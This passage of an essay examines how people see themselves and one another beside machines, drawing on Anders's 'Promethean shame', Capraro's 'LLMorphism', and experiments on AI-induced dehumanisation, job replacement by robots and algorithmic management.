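Henry Bradford, a mathematician who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, is less confident. Becoming good enough to contribute to mathematics takes years of effort, and he fears that bright young people may no longer have a reason to make that effort. The internal goods of mathematics will remain, but students may need years of training before they experience many of them, and the prospect of a career has until now helped people persevere.

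Part of the solution may be to change which work advances a researcher's career. Bessis says the old system of rewarding whoever announced a theorem first could discourage understanding even without AI. He once announced a result on a conference slide and never wrote up the proof. Because he had already claimed the credit, nobody else had much incentive to write it up either. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026), Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, wants institutions to decide which activities will stay valuable as AI improves and start rewarding them in the current round of hiring.

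Reingold warns that one reform won't be enough, because machines may soon be better than people at explaining results, and later at inventing concepts. Reingold also suggests, more hopefully, that reliable AI could help anyone discover mathematics through conversation by asking questions instead of supplying answers. Fewer people might then make a living from mathematics, while many more might do it for its own sake, as most chess players now play chess.

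## What happens to people who see themselves as inferior machines?

Lee Sedol and many mathematicians felt a loss when machines overtook them at something they loved. In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956; English translation 2025), the German philosopher Günther Anders described a different reaction, in which people feel ashamed of themselves in front of a machine that has taken nothing from them. Psychologists have since tested related reactions, and their results support some parts of his account better than others.

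### Promethean shame

In 1942 Anders, a refugee from Nazi Germany, visited a technology exhibition in California with a friend he calls T. When the machines started up, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought T. was ashamed that his hands were clumsy and outdated compared with such precise equipment. He named the feeling Promethean shame, after the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire for humanity.

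In Anders's view, T. was ashamed of having been born instead of made. Engineers design machines for a purpose and can replace worn parts, but nobody designed T.'s hands, and he couldn't exchange them for a better model. An essay from Bard College quotes Anders's description of a human being, seen from the standpoint of technical devices, as a "defective design." According to Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, Promethean shame is new in history because it doesn't require another person or a god to be watching. Someone alone with a machine can feel it and wish to be as easy to repair and replace.

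Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* quotes another scene, in which a man sees a working computer for the first time. Anders says only a clown would exclaim how great people are to have built it. The man murmurs at what the machine can do, and it "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame". He feels no pride because he had no part in building it. Most people know the products around them only as things to buy, so a clever machine reminds them of what they can't do themselves.

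Anders thought this shame leads people to adapt themselves to machines, and he used the English term "human engineering" for such efforts. Aircraft of the time could withstand more acceleration and thinner air than their pilots, so researchers tested how much a human body could endure. People were applying step 2 of the machine comparison, the choice of a standard for ranking, to themselves when they judged the pilot's body by what the aircraft could withstand.

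Anders did think people fall short in one respect, because they can make far more than they can imagine or feel. He called this mismatch the Promethean gap. People could build hydrogen bombs but couldn't properly imagine or mourn the deaths these would cause. He wanted them to stretch their imagination through something like the spiritual exercises of Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits. So he too found people inadequate, but in their ability to answer for what they make, which a faster or more precise body would not improve.

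### Who sets the speed of the line

In *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, Dawsey (2026) makes a Marxist objection to this account. Anders claimed that industrial workers longed to overcome their physical limits so they could meet the demands of production. Dawsey replies that this attributes the shame to mechanisation and leaves out capitalism. Anders has little to say about competition, profit or the owners who decide which machines to build and how to use them. He thought class distinctions mattered less than they once had, and wrote that it would be absurd to separate a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one.

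He had a point about the bomb, but in a factory the employer chooses the speed that workers fail to match. In Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times* (1936), which Political Theology Network uses to illustrate the contest between worker and machine, the company's president orders the assembly line to run faster, and a man who can't keep up ends up inside the machinery. He could do the job on a slower line. A worker who blames his own body has less reason to demand a slower line, so his shame is also convenient for the employer.

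Dawsey's objection is less convincing for the exhibition, where T. hid his hands even though no employer expected him to compete with the machines. But Anders relied on his own interpretation of a few scenes, and he may have read too much into one man's posture.

### Seeing people as language models

Unlike the machines at the exhibition, large language models (LLMs) talk, and people have long treated fluent speech as evidence of a mind. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (May 2026) argues that this invites a new mistake. If LLMs can speak like people, someone may infer that people think like LLMs. Capraro calls this belief LLMorphism and considers it a bias, because two very different processes can produce similar sentences.

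LLMorphism is the belief that people work like language models. It is the reverse of anthropomorphism, in which people attribute a human mind to something that isn't human, such as by thinking a chatbot is lonely. Someone with an LLMorphic view of themselves might think their own apology was just a string of likely words. The belief also differs from dehumanisation, which usually concerns other people and often involves contempt, because a person can think that everybody works like a language model without thinking less of anyone.

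Capraro expects the belief to spread through the vocabulary of AI, as people begin to talk about their own "training data" or "hallucinations". Altman used this vocabulary when he remarked on the energy needed to train a human, and the people who told Vallor "But so are we" made the inference Capraro describes.

The paper proposes five ways in which LLMorphism could do harm:

- **Replaceability.** Employers who see workers as producers of text may think that replacing them is natural as well as cheap.
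- **Fluency.** A school may accept a well-written answer as proof of understanding, or a company may mistake an expert's report for the judgment behind it.
- **Thinner agency.** If people see an action as output from earlier inputs, they may ask less about the person's reasons, intentions or negligence. Blame, apology and forgiveness all depend on such questions.
- **Disembodiment.** A doctor may concentrate on what a patient says and overlook slow movements or an anxious face.
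- **Weaker standards of evidence.** People may judge claims by how plausible they sound instead of asking what supports them.

Capraro calls these ideas hypotheses and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has. It is also unclear whether frequent AI use makes people more prone to the belief or teaches them enough about the models to see how people differ from them.

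Whether the belief is a bias also depends on how far someone takes it. Capraro accepts that people predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, and cites research in which next-word prediction partly matched the brain's responses to language. Someone who thinks small talk works this way may be roughly right. But it is a mistake to extend the idea to all human thought, including the parts that depend on a body, feelings or having to answer for what one says.

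### When a robot dances

Researchers have direct evidence on the related question of whether people who see more humanity in machines see less of it in other people. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) reports five preregistered experiments that tested this. In each, some participants saw or read about AI that seemed to have social and emotional abilities, while others saw or read about AI that seemed to have fewer. In the first, participants watched the same humanoid robot either dancing or running an obstacle course, then said how far they would support replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and making them wear tracking wristbands.

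| Participants | Description of the AI | Measure | More social AI | Less social AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Robot dancing or doing parkour | Support for harsh treatment, 1 to 7 | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| 451, in two halves | The same robot, with ordinary abilities | Dehumanisation of people, 1 to 7 | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| | The same robot, with X-ray and infrared vision | Dehumanisation of people, 1 to 7 | 2.83 | 3.16 |
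| 651 | Therapy program or survey program | Dehumanisation of people, 1 to 7 | 3.12 | 2.86 |
| 280 | Article praising or doubting AI's empathy | Chose an Amazon gift card after reading about harsh conditions in its warehouses | 65% | 52% |
| 331 | Assistant that responds to customers' moods or one that summarises their details | Gave a 25-cent bonus to support customer service workers' mental health | 37% | 50% |

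The differences on the seven-point scales range from about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small. In the first experiment, the difference was 0.38 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61 percent of the time a randomly chosen person who had watched the dancing would be more accepting of harsh treatment than one who had watched the parkour, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

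Kim and McGill attribute the results to what they call assimilation, in which people see AI and humans as more alike and so see humans as less human. In the gift card experiment, participants rated AI and a typical person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully mature human being). Those who had read about empathetic AI rated AI higher than other participants did (41 versus 27) but rated the typical person lower (78 versus 83).

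The effect reversed for the robot with X-ray vision, and participants who saw it dance dehumanised people less than those who saw it do parkour. If people thought less of humans because machines were superior, the robot's superhuman powers should have made the effect stronger. Intelligence alone didn't lower participants' view of people either. In the experiment with the therapy program, a third group read about an AI that made sophisticated medical diagnoses, and their score of 2.92 was not clearly different from the 2.86 for the survey program. The machine's resemblance to people, rather than its superiority, seems to have lowered participants' view of humanity.

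Some of the experiments' results have other possible explanations. An enthusiastic article about AI may make readers feel warmer towards technology companies, including Amazon. In the last experiment, only the description of the less social assistant mentioned transferring customers to a human operator, which may have reminded participants of the workers who needed the money. The *Methodological Details Appendix* describes a further study without these problems, in which 844 people read about a furniture website and could pledge up to 5,000 bonus points to a housing charity. Those who read about a site with an AI designer pledged an average of 1,318 points if the designer had a friendly mascot and chatted naturally, and 1,716 if it used menus. When the site had no AI, the mascot made no clear difference.

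People may rarely see enough feeling in real AI systems for this to matter much. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 AI systems and other entities, and judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. But Kim and McGill's participants rated the dancing robot's capacity to feel at only 1.76 out of 7, compared with 1.45 for the parkour version. Either a very slight impression of feeling is enough to change how people see one another, or something other than assimilation explains part of the result.

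### Prizing what machines lack

Hearing about AI can also make people value human qualities more. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments that Santoro and Monin ran with nearly 5,000 participants in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. The researchers listed 20 human attributes. AI shared ten of them, such as using logic and remembering things, while the other ten, such as feeling love, being moral and having a sense of humour, seemed distinctively human. In the main test, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

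Participants who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. They didn't downgrade the attributes that humans share with machines, though Santoro and Monin had expected them to. Those who learned that machines were good at logic thought logic was as important to being human as before.

This doesn't contradict Kim and McGill's findings, because Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human, while Kim and McGill asked how much humanity people have. Someone can decide that love matters more than they thought and still regard a stranger on the telephone as cold. The studies also presented different kinds of AI. An article about machines that calculate and predict invites a contrast with human feeling, but the contrast is harder to see when a program responds to feelings. If this explains the different results, AI companions that seem affectionate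 could weaken the effect that Santoro and Monin found. Santoro and Monin ask what people will think makes them human once machines have more of the attributes on the second list.

Emphasising what people have in common can make them kinder to one another. In 2020 Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray reported six studies with 3,312 participants in which thinking about robot workers reduced prejudice against people of other races and religions, apparently because differences between people seemed smaller beside a robot. But Esade's *The invisible shift* describes research by Adam Waytz and colleagues in which people who feared automation were more likely to support punitive immigration policies. Those who imagined losing their own job to a robot were also more likely to say that immigrants should be the first to lose theirs. The reaction may depend on whether people see robots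 as a contrast to all of humanity or as rivals for their own jobs.

### Losing a job to a robot

*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that losing a job to a machine is less humiliating than losing it to a person, contrary to what Anders's view implies. Participants imagined a company that would replace its staff with either new employees or robots. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67 percent of those who imagined watching from outside preferred human replacements, compared with 40 percent of those who imagined losing their own job.

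People are less upset at losing their job to a robot than to another person, apparently because they judge their own worth mainly by comparing themselves with other people. A human replacement suggests that someone else is a better employee, while a robot is a different kind of thing. Replacement by a person also hurt less if that person relied on AI, according to Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019). The project comprised 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, and the pattern also appeared among people who had recently become unemployed.

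Participants also saw robots as a greater threat to their future income. Puntoni told the Rotterdam School of Management (2019) that people realise the difference in ability may be permanent. A worker can hope to catch up with a colleague, but not with a machine that keeps improving. Participants thus separated two claims that the machine comparison combines. They took the robot as a sign that their skills might become economically obsolete, but felt less of a threat to their worth.

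This is good evidence against Promethean shame as a universal reaction, though it is from 2019. People may compare themselves more readily with a system that writes reports and answers emails like a colleague than with a robot arm. Someone who wants to be the best, like Lee Sedol, may also feel differently from someone who imagines losing an ordinary job.

Taking automation less personally could also make people less likely to resist it. Fuchs suggested that employee representatives might protest less about jobs lost to machines than about jobs lost to outsourcing. Less protest would weaken one of the pressures that Duvenaud expects institutions to stop facing.

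### When an algorithm rates the work

People can show the same muted reaction when their manager is a machine. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people did repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or both. The AI gave lower ratings and cut pay by 40 percent, but the workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. They reacted less emotionally to the AI's judgment than to a person's. The paper warns that this could allow "silent exploitation", because anger at unfair treatment normally helps restrain bosses.

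Algorithmic management may also change how workers treat one another. *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, by Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,153 participants, including evidence from real workplaces. People whose managers used algorithms were less willing to help their colleagues. According to HackerNoon's *The Human Toll of Algorithmic Management*, these people had come to see their co-workers more as tools.

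In an interview with the TUM School of Management (2024), the researchers said that willingness to help fell when an algorithm helped to evaluate performance, but not when it helped to plan work schedules. Workers could therefore accept some direction from a machine without becoming less helpful. Evaluation may have made them less helpful because a score draws attention to what a colleague produces and away from everything else about them.

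### Mechanism without the ranking

La Mettrie expected people who accepted that they were machines to treat one another better, and studies of sentencing provide some evidence for this. In 2012 Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery asked 181 US state judges to sentence an imaginary psychopath for a violent attack. The judges who also read expert testimony about the biological causes of psychopathy gave an average of 12.8 years, compared with 13.9 from the others. In 2014 Azim Shariff and colleagues also found that people recommended shorter prison sentences after reading mechanistic explanations of human behaviour.

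The effect may not be general. Oliver Genschow and colleagues later combined 145 experiments that tried to change people's belief in free will, often by telling them that physical causes determine everything they do. The experiments did weaken the belief, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that this changed behaviour or moral judgments. In a 2013 meta-analysis, however, Erlend Kvaale and colleagues found that biological explanations of mental disorders made people more pessimistic about recovery, though they also made people blame patients less.

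A mechanistic view of people seems to have mixed and fairly weak effects, and it doesn't determine how anyone should respond to a mistake. If a nurse gives the wrong dose at the end of a twelve-hour shift, a mechanist may explain the mistake by the effect of tiredness on attention and conclude that the hospital should shorten the shift. Someone who ranks people against machines may accept the same explanation but conclude that the hospital should replace the nurse with a machine that doesn't get tired. That might be better for patients, but it can mean blaming the nurse for a fault in the working conditions.

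The experiments don't settle whether ranking is the main source of harm. Kim and McGill's superhuman robot made people seem more human, which counts against the idea. But the robot had X-ray vision, which nobody expects of a person, so it didn't beat participants at anything they took pride in. Granulo and Caprioli's results suggest that having a machine score people at work is harmful, but a score can compare workers with one another rather than with machines. In a better test, researchers would tell one group that people are biological machines, a second that AI does their job better than they do, a third both and a fourth neither. They would then measure how participants judged mistakes, treated other people and felt about themselves.

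Anders had a personal reason to doubt that a theory was the main problem. He dedicated his book to his father, the psychologist William Stern, who had devised the intelligence quotient and also defended the idea of the person against psychologists who saw no need for it. According to Dawsey, Stern blamed a mistaken scientific outlook for reducing people to things. Anders thought the cause was the "way humans actually treat humans", and that his father had understood this only after the Nazis drove him out of Germany.
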